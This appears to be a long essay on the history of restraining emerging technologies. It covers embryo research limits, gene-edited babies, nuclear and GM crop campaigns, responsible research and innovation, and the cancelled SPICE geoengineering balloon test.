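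Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) presents the public dialogue that the council drew on. Participants wanted a clear limit in law, research that benefits the public, and strong oversight. Norah Fogarty, a scientist who supports the proposal, defended the 110-person citizens' summit as a normal size for such exercises.

Smajdor was less impressed, because participants had learned about the likely benefits from scientists who would gain from a longer limit. Scientists had also promised that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, and Smajdor thinks those promises now look exaggerated. This is a fair reason to be wary of scientists' forecasts, but it doesn't show that the research would be useless. To study a living embryo in its third week, scientists must either grow one or find a substitute.

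The reasons for choosing a limit have also changed. McLaren chose day 14 because of what happens to the embryo then. Greely proposes a limit based on when embryos would be most useful to researchers, which is in the first four or five weeks, because embryos that young are very hard to obtain from miscarriages and abortions. The Nuffield Council's choice of 30 days also depends partly on what scientists want to observe. That makes the limit more useful to science, but harder to defend when scientists want to observe later stages of development.

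Parliament would have to change the law before anyone in Britain could use the extra days. The 14-day limit has therefore held for the ten years since laboratories came close to reaching it, longer than one would expect if it were only symbolic. But scientists and their advisers have also pressed hardest to move it during those years.

### Embryos made from stem cells

Researchers have meanwhile found a partial way around the limit. Under the right conditions, human stem cells organise themselves into structures that resemble part or nearly all of an early embryo. Scientists can make these embryo models in large numbers and alter their genes more easily than those of real embryos.

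Embryo models are grown from stem cells, so a legal limit counted from fertilisation does not fit them. Clark and colleagues note that most legislation does not treat the models as embryos, and the ISSCR exempted them from the 14-day rule in 2021. It asked for specialist review only of "integrated" models, which have the cell types they would need to develop further as a whole embryo might. An update by the ISSCR (2025) dropped this distinction and now requires every three-dimensional model to have a scientific purpose, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. The society also forbids scientists to put a model into a womb or to grow one in the laboratory until it might be able to survive.

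Stem-cell-based embryo models are partly a success for moderate regulation, since they let scientists learn about early development without using embryos. The limit on embryo research may have encouraged some laboratories to work on them, although their practical advantages would probably have attracted researchers anyway. But the more closely a model resembles a real embryo, the weaker the case for treating it differently. Ethicists and scientists are still working out when a model should be treated like an embryo. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents a recent framework by Naomi Moris and colleagues.

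### Cloning reports and stem cell money in the United States

American commissions also advised on embryos, but Congress seldom turned their advice into law. After Scottish scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, President Clinton gave his bioethics commission 90 days to report on human cloning. According to Philippidis, an editor at *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News*, the commission called cloning a child morally unacceptable and asked for a law against it, but left room to reconsider if cloning became safe.

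In 2002, President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics also recommended a ban on cloning children. Ten members wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for medical research, and seven wanted to allow it under regulation. Congress enacted neither the ban nor the moratorium.

Thomas Murray, who served on Clinton's commission, told Philippidis that such reports matter because they set the terms of later debate. That may be so, but it is hard to see what the reports prevented. No one has credibly reported cloning a child, and the danger to the child would have deterred most scientists even without a commission's advice.

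Limits on funding had a more measurable effect. To obtain embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any kind of cell in the body, scientists at the time had to destroy an embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

Bush announced the funding limits and the creation of the Council on Bioethics in the same speech, so the effects of those limits are evidence of presidential power rather than of the influence of commissions.

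Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated those effects in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), using citations to track later research. American output fell 35 to 40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered, mainly thanks to scientists at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners. The policy seems to have delayed the research and shifted it toward scientists whose universities or foreign partners gave them more ways around the limits.

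The council later looked for a compromise. In a 2005 paper, it discussed four ways to obtain similar cells without destroying embryos, including turning ordinary body cells back into stem cells. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka did this with mouse cells in 2006. He was already working on the method when the paper came out, so the paper probably made little difference. President Obama lifted the 2001 limits in 2009.

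### He Jiankui and the summit statements

The gene-editing tool CRISPR lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen point and try to rewrite it. If they edit an early embryo, the child can pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and had broad public support.

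In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

The scientific establishment did not respond by permanently ruling out edited babies. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the organisers of the 2023 summit said heritable editing had not been shown to be safe and effective, and that public debate was unfinished. The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines had moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted", according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, and some critics thought this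 change prepared the way for it.

The United States indirectly bans trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Nobody can legally run such a trial without the FDA, and for about a decade Congress has attached to its annual spending bills a passage of roughly 100 words that forbids the agency to consider one. Congress has to renew the measure every year. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that it has "held a line" and allowed time for debate.

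### Advice, funding rules and criminal law

| Restraint | Whom it binds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit statement on edited embryos | Nobody by law | He Jiankui ignored it |
| American cloning reports, 1997 and 2002 | Nobody unless Congress acts | Congress passed no ban |
| 14-day norm in the United States | Scientists whose reviewers and funders follow it | The 2016 team stopped in time |
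| 2001 stem cell funding limits | Scientists using federal money | Research fell behind, then largely recovered |
| Annual ban on FDA review | Anyone seeking a legal American trial | Some companies have considered going abroad |
| British law of 1990 | Everyone in Britain | The 2016 team stopped in time |

Advice can work when scientists depend on people who take it seriously. A university biologist who ignores the ISSCR may lose a review board's approval, and a journal may refuse the paper. He Jiankui's case shows that one determined person can get past these checks. His case is well known, but nobody can count the scientists who were tempted and held back. For years afterwards, no one else reported births from gene-edited embryos.

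Funding rules affect only people who want the money, so a company with private investors can ignore them. They can still slow a field in which most laboratories depend on one funder, as they did in the United States after 2001.

Criminal law applies to rich and poor laboratories alike, and British scientists have had little room to reinterpret it. Legislators can also make exceptions. In 2015 Britain became the first country to allow two techniques that replace faulty mitochondrial DNA in an egg or embryo, so that women with certain inherited diseases can have healthier children. But a national law applies only within the country, and the British one took six years to pass even though a committee's recommendation was ready. It also passed before any laboratory had a method that depended on breaking it.

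### Companies that want to edit embryos

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first to say publicly that it planned to create gene-edited babies. The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started Origin Genomics.

Another company, Preventive, says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic diseases. Bootstrap Bio also hopes to enhance desirable traits. It was raising money in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025).

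Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because IVF clinics can usually test several embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass one of them to every embryo. The number could reach the thousands in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, concluded at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that editing was useful only for enhancement, and said most people in the room wanted smarter babies.

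The safety problem is also hard to solve. CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, or change them in different ways. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a good result does not show that the rest are healthy. Newer tools make fewer errors but do not remove this difficulty. Berry thought a well-funded team could produce a pregnancy abroad in 12 to 24 months, but three scientific and industry bodies estimated in May 2025 that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

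Supporters of the companies cite a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease. But majorities in 16 of those countries also considered research on gene editing a misuse of technology, which makes it hard to argue from the survey that the public has given its permission.

Patent holders can impose limits too. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the newer gene-editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them to make heritable changes in people. Non-profit and government laboratories do not need a written licence for internal research, but a company that wanted to sell pregnancies using edited embryos probably would need one.

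Some of the companies have looked for places with looser rules. Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Undark. Bootstrap Bio has discussed testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras.

Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States and obey the law. But Tie has also suggested using state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, a critic. In September 2026 the company was testing its method on cells in New York, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

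## 1970–2005: campaigns that said no

Opponents of embryo research nearly won a ban in Britain. Campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops did stop those technologies in several countries. These campaigns are a useful comparison with the moderates because they asked for more and had fewer allies in industry.

### Four countries and their reactors

Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the best-known comparison of anti-nuclear movements, covers France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. All four countries planned many reactors and had large protest movements in the 1970s. Kitschelt explained the movements' different results by how easily critics could get a hearing and how well the government could carry out a policy against resistance.

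| Country | Critics could get a hearing | Government could push a policy through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | After a 1980 referendum, parliament planned to close all reactors by 2010 |
| United States | Yes | No | Hearings and lawsuits slowed construction, and companies cancelled many reactors |
| West Germany | Mostly no | No | Site occupations and lawsuits delayed or stopped several reactors |
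| France | No | Yes | The programme went ahead with few changes |

Protesters adapted to the system they faced. Swedes and Americans mostly lobbied, went to court or campaigned for votes, while the French and Germans more often occupied building sites. If Kitschelt is right, even a very strong French movement would have achieved little.

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb complains that researchers kept returning to the same four countries and overlooked public opinion and disagreements among elites. Kolb compared the nuclear capacity that 18 rich countries had planned with what they had built before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Political institutions affected how much of the planned capacity countries built, but so did public opinion, divisions among elites and whether the movement had chosen a realistic goal.

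Kolb expected it to be easier to keep nuclear power out than to get rid of it. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, activists were fighting plans for nuclear power before anyone had spent much money on reactors. Lock-in makes it rare for a country to reverse course after building a plant, but in 1978 Austrian voters narrowly decided not to switch on the finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf.

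### Protest, costs and demand

Judging these movements against planned capacity overstates their effect, because electricity companies had planned too many reactors. American demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year in the decades before the 1973 oil crisis and much more slowly afterwards. At 7% a year, demand doubles in ten years. At 3%, it rises by about a third, so a company that had prepared for the faster growth would need only about a third of the new capacity it had planned. Interest rates and construction costs also rose. Many companies would have cancelled reactors even if nobody had protested, and Kolb acknowledges that some scholars doubt whether protest caused the cuts at all.

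The effects of protest and cost are hard to separate completely. A lawsuit that delays a half-built reactor leaves its owner paying interest with no electricity to sell. The movement therefore caused some of the rise in costs, though nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much.

Comparing countries helps a little, since growth slowed in France too, yet France kept building reactors. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* points out that countries with their own gas or oil planned small nuclear programmes and could more easily listen to critics. But West Germany and France both relied heavily on imports, for 58% and 75% of their energy, and their nuclear debates still went very differently. The article attributes this difference to the state's ties with the nuclear industry and the channels open to critics.

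Economics probably explains most of the American cancellations. Politics explains more in Austria, Denmark and Sweden, where voters or parliaments made an explicit decision.

Some of those decisions have not lasted. Sweden missed its 2010 deadline, and its parliament voted that year to allow new reactors at existing sites. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. But Germany did close its last three reactors in 2023, and Zwentendorf has never run. Even where parliaments have changed their minds, the refusal held for a long time, and Sweden has not started up a new reactor since 1985.

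Refusing a reactor also leaves open what to use instead. For years after Denmark rejected nuclear power, most of its electricity still came from coal.

### German drug companies in the 1980s

The German Greens, who grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, soon applied its arguments to genetic engineering. They compared an escape of modified bacteria to a leak of radioactive material. Women's groups and religious conservatives joined them, and some critics linked the new genetics to Nazi eugenics.

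In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied how the protests affected six drug companies, which made up about 80% of the research-intensive part of the German industry. They read company documents and 295 newspaper articles, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

The campaign failed by the usual measures. A 1990 law permitted most of what activists wanted to ban. Customers did not object to genetically engineered drugs from abroad, and executives rejected the activists' arguments in public and in private.

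The protests still changed investment decisions. Biotechnology became awkward for ambitious executives to champion, and their colleagues in the chemicals business gained another argument for spending the money on chemicals. A former head of research recalled that some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise it.

Delay did even more to put companies off, so activists who could not persuade a company could still make its project unattractive by slowing it down. Approval of a biotechnology plant could take a few months in conservative Bavaria, but it took Hoechst four years or more in Frankfurt, where a Green environment minister blocked its permits for a time. One executive told the interviewers that, as a rule of thumb, going 50% over budget on development cuts a drug's total return by 10%, but launching a year late cuts it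 by 30%.

In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany. Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, and BASF put its main biotechnology research centre near Boston. These moves split the work among foreign subsidiaries that were not used to developing a drug together. In the 1990s all three companies were less successful than their smaller rivals at launching biotechnology products.

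Two of the more successful companies, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, were drug specialists in places with little protest. The study is hard to interpret because the companies that activists targeted most were also large chemical groups, which might have neglected biotechnology anyway, and six cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The most informative case is Schering, which was based in Berlin, a centre of the protests. It held back from biotechnology in the late 1980s, but new managers sold several of its chemical businesses and bought two American biotechnology companies in 1990. Schering went on to launch products, so a determined company could get around the protests, partly by going abroad.

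### How GM food left European shops

In the early 1990s German activists turned from drugs to food, where campaigners across Europe had much more success. The standard account is Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*. Farmers first planted GM crops on a large scale in 1996. In March of that year, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people.

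Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 53% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece, but only from 22% to 25% in the Netherlands, according to surveys cited in Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (2018).

Campaigners put pressure on supermarkets, which Schurman and Munro describe as "both very powerful and very vulnerable". A few large chains dominated European food retailing and competed with one another on quality. When Iceland, a British chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food, nearly every big European supermarket and food manufacturer followed. They could still buy non-GM soya and maize, so the change cost them fairly little. Food processors then asked their suppliers for non-GM crops, and some farmers outside Europe stopped planting GM seed because they feared nobody in Europe would buy the harvest.

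Campaigners wanted only to have a product removed, so supermarkets were less able to shape this demand to their own purposes than they had been with organic food.

Schurman's *Fighting "frankenfoods"* treats this industry structure as a primary reason the campaign succeeded in Europe. In *Targeting capital* (2009), Schurman and Munro compare Britain, where activists "effectively closed" the market, with the United States, where a similar movement had a "negligible impact". American retailers were less concentrated than the companies that handled and processed food, so pressure on shops did not reach as far up the supply chain.

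### The halt in approvals

The campaign also worked through regulators. Under European rules from 1990, any organism made by genetic engineering needed special approval, whatever its new trait was, and each member state could object or ask for more data. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were already cautious. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave officials in these countries scientific papers and put them in touch with sympathetic scientists. The companies' applications, which one activist remembered as "really quite sketchy", made this easier.

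By 1998 so many requests for data had piled up that approvals stopped. The French government had supported biotechnology as recently as 1997, but in 1999 it pushed for a suspension of all commercial approvals. The halt ended in 2004, but ending it changed little in farming. The EU approved a GM potato in 2010, but it was soon off the market, and a court annulled the approval in 2013. In 2018 European farmers could legally grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that covered about 100,000 hectares in Spain.

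GM crops spread elsewhere while European approvals were frozen. The area planted worldwide nearly tripled, from 27.8 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, and reached 185 million by 2016.

European resistance affected which GM crops Americans grew. Messer, reviewing *Fighting for the Future of Food*, recounts that Monsanto gave up on GM potatoes and wheat because food companies, and eventually farmers, feared losing customers at home and abroad. American GM crops are largely soya, maize and cotton, which mostly reach people as animal feed, processed ingredients or clothing. Calling the effect in America "negligible" therefore seems too strong, even though the American movement did not get the ban it wanted.

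In *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (2010), Schurman and Munro trace some of the industry's trouble to its culture, or "lifeworld". They describe scientists' excitement spreading to managers, who then marketed GM seed as they would any other expensive product. The resulting hype outraged activists and gave them an easy target. Messer finds the account persuasive but thinks it gives too little weight to the many scientists who sincerely wanted to end hunger.

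*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* is more cautious about the victory, attributing it to unusual circumstances and saying the campaign deflected the European Commission's plans only "for a time".

### Costs of the campaign and the new rules

Critics say Europe's fears harmed poor countries. Countries that depended on selling food to Europe had reason to keep GM crops out, even if the crops might have helped their own farmers. In the late 1990s some of the largest companies also cut their investment in agriculture or concentrated on a few crops. Companies can most easily afford expensive approvals for crops with huge sales, so the campaign may have discouraged work on minor crops and helped the big companies it opposed.

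The critics' favourite example is golden rice, which scientists modified to provide vitamin A. They announced it in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021, and a Philippine court revoked that permission in 2024. The first version contained too little of the vitamin's precursor to help much, so campaigners can't be responsible for the whole delay. But vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children, so even a few years' delay could matter a great deal.

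The dispute later gave European officials a motive for responsible research and innovation, and has shaped the rules for gene-edited plants. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that these plants fell under the existing GM law. According to the European Commission, the EU adopted a separate regulation for them on 17 June 2026, which will apply from 17 July 2028.

Under the regulation, gene-edited plants with a small number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will be exempt from GM law once officials have verified that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation (European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026)). Opponents were furious and complained that lawmakers had abolished minimum rights for consumers and plant breeders (EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026)).

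Parliament also insisted on excluding plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides from the easier route. Those were the main traits of the GM crops that activists fought in the 1990s. Nearly thirty years after approvals stopped, the new regulation relaxes the rules for a new technique but keeps strict ones for the crops the campaign first targeted.

### When radicals help moderates

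Refusal campaigns can also matter indirectly, by changing how people see moderates. A radical group may make them look reasonable by contrast, or it may discredit the whole cause.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with two online experiments, one on animal rights (1,116 people) and one on climate (1,656). Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The first group was randomly given radical or moderate aims, and radical or moderate tactics. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics included blocking traffic and throwing blood and entrails on delivery trucks, while moderate tactics included marching peacefully. The second group was always moderate, and everyone read the same description of it.

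| Measure | Other group peaceful | Other group radical |
|---|---|---|
| Support for moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Moderates gained a little support in both experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations each time. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive of the moderates about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had made no difference. The radicals lost far more support. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

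Radical aims had almost no effect on the moderates, so a group that demands a total ban but behaves politely may not help them much. Republicans and Democrats reacted in similar ways. The researchers also found no loss of support for the wider cause. But in six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, extreme protests made people identify less with the movements behind them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

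Participants read the two descriptions one after the other, which made them more likely to contrast the groups. No politician or newspaper told them that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues think opponents who linked the two groups could weaken the benefit or even reverse it.

Newer evidence is mixed but mostly favourable to the moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran one experiment on a British campaign over university catering (485 people) and another on an American campaign against fracking (455). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. When Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022, researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with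 greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The survey covered a real protest, but it had no comparison group of people who had not heard about it, so other news could have contributed to the result.

Radicals are therefore most likely to help when the public can tell them apart from moderates, and moderates can make this easier by publicly keeping their distance. Radicals are more likely to hurt when opponents can blame the whole movement for the worst incident, or when governments respond by restricting protest in general.

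All these experiments measured public opinion, but the moderates in this history often needed to persuade officials or companies. Refusers can give moderates bargaining power there by posing a threat, even if most people dislike the refusers and the moderates become no more popular. At Asilomar, for example, fear of outside restrictions helped persuade the scientists to accept precautions.

### Did refusal change more?

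Refusal campaigns that won usually changed more than the moderates did. Austria built a reactor and never used it. Europe grew 100,000 hectares of GM maize, about 0.05% of the world's GM crop area. Danish wind power was the only moderate effort in earlier decades that clearly had a comparable effect.

Campaigns against a technology had an easier job in one respect, because they needed to find someone who could block a project, such as a court, a minister or a few supermarket buyers, while supporters of appropriate technology needed people to pay for a new design, manufacture it and keep it working. Blocking a project could also cost little, as it did for the supermarkets.

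But the comparison favours refusal, because cancelled reactors are easy to count. Each has a site, a planned capacity and usually a cancellation date. If moderates had persuaded engineers to build a safer reactor instead, historians would need to work out what the original would have looked like. Many campaigns of refusal also failed, including most of the French protests against nuclear power.

A national victory can also make a movement's effect on a technology worldwide look larger than it was. German activists mainly drove genetic engineering to other countries. The European campaign against GM crops had more effect abroad because foreign farmers wanted to sell to Europe, but it did not stop GM soya from spreading across the Americas. Danish turbine builders had an advantage over these campaigns because other countries could buy and copy their design.

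Importing electricity does less to undermine a ban on reactors, because people worry about living near them. But Danes who had kept nuclear power out of their own country still lived across the water from Sweden's Barsebäck plant until its second reactor closed in 2005.

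## 2000 to today: responsible research and innovation

After the fight over GM crops, many European officials and scientists concluded that they had consulted the public too late. The next field to attract large research budgets was nanotechnology, which works with structures roughly a thousandth the width of a hair or smaller. These officials and scientists wanted to discuss it with the public before there were products to boycott. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) grew out of that effort.

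RRI also drew on technology assessment, the practice of studying a technology's likely effects so that politicians can act on them. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and it produced about 750 reports, including those on appropriate technology and bioethics commissions. A new Republican majority ended OTA's funding in 1995, when the office cost a little over $20 million a year. OTA had kept the trust of both parties by setting out options without choosing among them, but as a result few members of Congress had a strong reason to defend it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later took on some of its work, and several European parliaments kept their own assessment offices.

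Technology assessment offices advise politicians, who seldom design technologies themselves. In the 1980s, Dutch researchers therefore proposed "constructive" technology assessment, which brings engineers together with users and critics while a design can still change. The Human Genome Project's ethics programme had put scholars alongside the scientists but gave them no say over the sequencing. The founders of responsible research and innovation (RRI) wanted to go further and influence which research people did.

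Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, who all helped to start RRI, tell this history in *An unfinished journey?* (2021). By their account, the European Commission had mixed motives. Mad cow disease, dioxins in poultry and GM food had damaged trust in official science, and the Commission thought Europe could not compete unless people accepted new technologies. It also hoped that early criticism would improve the research, and believed that citizens in a democracy should have a say. The programme was therefore meant, from the start, partly to win public acceptance for new technologies.

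The European Commission named its plan "responsible research and innovation" before it had defined the term. In May 2011 it invited delegates, mostly academics and science policy officials, to a two-day workshop on the subject in Brussels. Few of them had heard of the term, and a Commission director opened the meeting by asking them to help define it. Less than a year later, the research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, announced that responsible research and innovation would be a theme of Horizon 2020.

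### Four dimensions or six keys

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, working in Britain, set out one detailed version in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). The framework's four dimensions are anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a large public funder, soon adopted a form of the framework as policy.

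Suppose a laboratory is developing nanoparticles for sunscreen. Anticipation means asking what could happen later, for instance if the particles wash off into rivers. Inclusion means involving people outside the laboratory, such as water companies and people with sensitive skin. Reflexivity means examining the researchers' own assumptions, perhaps that customers care a great deal about sunscreen being invisible. Responsiveness means changing the work because of what the researchers learn, for example by choosing a different coating or dropping the project. Only responsiveness changes the technology, since a laboratory could do the other three thoroughly and still make the sunscreen it had planned.

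The Commission turned RRI into a list of six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics and governance. Academics who knew the earlier versions were puzzled, because those had said nothing about gender and very little about science education. Owen and colleagues explain that the keys matched the headings of an existing Commission programme, so its staff could continue their work under the new name. The Commission later dropped governance, which it found too hard to implement.

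A university can measure its progress on the keys more easily than its reflexivity, for example by counting its female professors or freely available papers. Gender equality and open access are also worthwhile in themselves. But a laboratory can improve on both without changing the technology it works on, so progress on the keys is weak evidence that technologies changed direction.

### SPICE and the five criteria

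The clearest test of the British version came before the framework was published, in a project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). When the volcano Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the world by about 0.5°C the following year. Some scientists wondered whether people could do the same on purpose, as a form of solar geoengineering. In 2010 British research councils gave SPICE £1.6 million to study which particles might work, how to deliver them and what they would do to the climate.

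One small part of SPICE was an outdoor test. The engineers planned to hold up a hose with a helium balloon at a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up it to a height of one kilometre, a twentieth of the height a real system would need. They wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. The test would have released 150 litres of water, about two baths. Nobody seriously thought the water could do harm, so the argument was about what the test might lead to.

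EPSRC, the main funder, would not release the money for the test until the team had passed a "stage gate", a review partway through the project. The team had to satisfy five criteria:

1. It had identified the risks of the test and could manage them.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had a plan for explaining clearly what SPICE was and what it was for.
4. It had described the possible future uses and effects of the technology, and had a way to review them as knowledge improved.
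5. It had a way to find out what the public and other interested groups thought about those uses.

Engineers are used to the first two, but the other three required the team to answer for a technology that did not exist yet, which many of them had never had to do.

An independent panel chaired by Macnaghten reviewed the plans in June 2011. It was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria. The team kept preparing and in September told journalists about a test planned for October. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* quotes the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, acknowledging at the briefing that the subject was "controversial and potentially alarming".

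The ETC Group, which campaigns against several new technologies, soon wrote a letter calling on the government to stop the test, and more than 50 organisations supported it. At about the same time, in late September, EPSRC postponed the test for around six months so that the team could do more public engagement.

Meanwhile, social scientists had been asking members of the public about the test in day-long discussions. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues reported in *Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project* (2013) that almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, though very few were comfortable with using the technology. This suggests that a better-informed public would not have vetoed the balloon. But the groups were too small to represent the whole country, and they had more time to think about the test than most people reading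 a headline.

### The patent and the cancellation

About a year into the project, members of the SPICE team learned the details of a patent application for a similar delivery system. Scientific American's *Canceled* reported that the applicants were Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop that led to SPICE, and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team. They had filed it before SPICE was proposed. The Conversation reported that the funders had known of the potential conflict of interest before awarding the grant, and that nobody was suggesting the applicants had behaved improperly. The research councils nevertheless started an external investigation.

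The patent caused trouble because SPICE had promised to publish its results and not to profit from them. Hunt said the applicants expected no revenue and would put any they received into a trust fund for climate charities. He thought it would be worse if an oil company got the patents first. Stephen Salter (2012), an emeritus professor of engineering design at Edinburgh, told a geoengineering mailing list that the fuss made no sense. He argued that a patent does not prevent research, and that this one covered solid particles while SPICE planned to spray a liquid. Salter was probably right about patent law, but the team members worried about whether the public would believe that they had no financial interest in the result.

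In May 2012 the team cancelled the test. Several of the people involved gave slightly different reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012).

Watson gave three reasons for cancelling. First, there were no international rules for geoengineering, and Watson personally thought even a harmless demonstration was "somewhat premature", though many colleagues disagreed. Second, the patent had caused "significant discomfort". Third, discussing both problems properly would take so long that the results would be of little use to the project, which was running out of time. Watson stressed that these were personal views, but that all the partners had agreed to cancel.

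Hunt said more bluntly that EPSRC had not given the go-ahead, that the engineers could not spend its money without permission, and that they had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, a University of Exeter climate scientist outside the project, also thought the uncleared stage gate was reason enough to postpone the test. Physics World reported that the team gave the same reason in a statement.

### What stopped the balloon?

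The stage gate is the most likely reason the test was stopped. If EPSRC had paid for the test without conditions, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011, when the team was ready. SPICE had only begun in the autumn of 2010, so some members might have heard about the patent just before or after the flight. Finding out then could have embarrassed them, but it would have left much less time to stop the test.

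News reports gave the patent more prominence than this, and *Nature* put it in its headline. The patent probably turned a delay into a cancellation, because it gave the team another dispute to settle and made them less willing to fight. Watson's doubts about the lack of rules also mattered. A team leader who badly wanted to fly the balloon might have pressed EPSRC for an answer or asked for an extension.

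The campaigners' part is harder to judge. The panel had asked for more work in June, three months before the letter, so the campaigners did not create the objections. But preparations continued through the summer, and EPSRC postponed the test only when the opposition became public. The letter and the postponement came too close together to tell whether EPSRC would have acted without the letter. As at Asilomar, moderates may have gained more because others were threatening something worse.

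SPICE was therefore a case of steering, but a very small one. Hunt said "almost all" of the project was going ahead as normal, including the computer models of pumps and balloons. The engineers flew kites to test how wind affects a tether. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, called the balloon "an optional extra" to more important science.

### Solar geoengineering after SPICE

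Within about ten years, people were launching balloons carrying sulphur dioxide, which was more provocative than SPICE's plan to spray only water at one kilometre. SRM360's *SATAN* describes a balloon launched from Buckinghamshire in September 2022 that released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere. The organiser was an independent researcher with private money, so no research council could demand a review. According to SRM360, a small American company, Make Sunsets, has launched weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide since 2023 and sold "cooling credits" that nobody has verified.

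The British government has also returned to the subject with far more money. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on its Exploring Climate Cooling programme, about 35 times the SPICE grant before adjusting for inflation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to ARIA’s announcement on research projects*, Pete Irvine, a solar geoengineering researcher at the University of Chicago, called it the field's largest single funding effort to date.

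| Work | What happens outdoors | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE, cancelled in 2012 | 150 litres of water at 1 km | EPSRC, as funder |
| SATAN, 2022 | About 400 g of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere | No public funder |
| Make Sunsets, since 2023 | Small amounts of sulphur dioxide | No public funder, though regulators have taken an interest |
| ARIA programme | Small tests with reversible or short-lived effects | ARIA's chief executive, after a committee's advice |
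| Stardust, a company | Undisclosed | No public funder |

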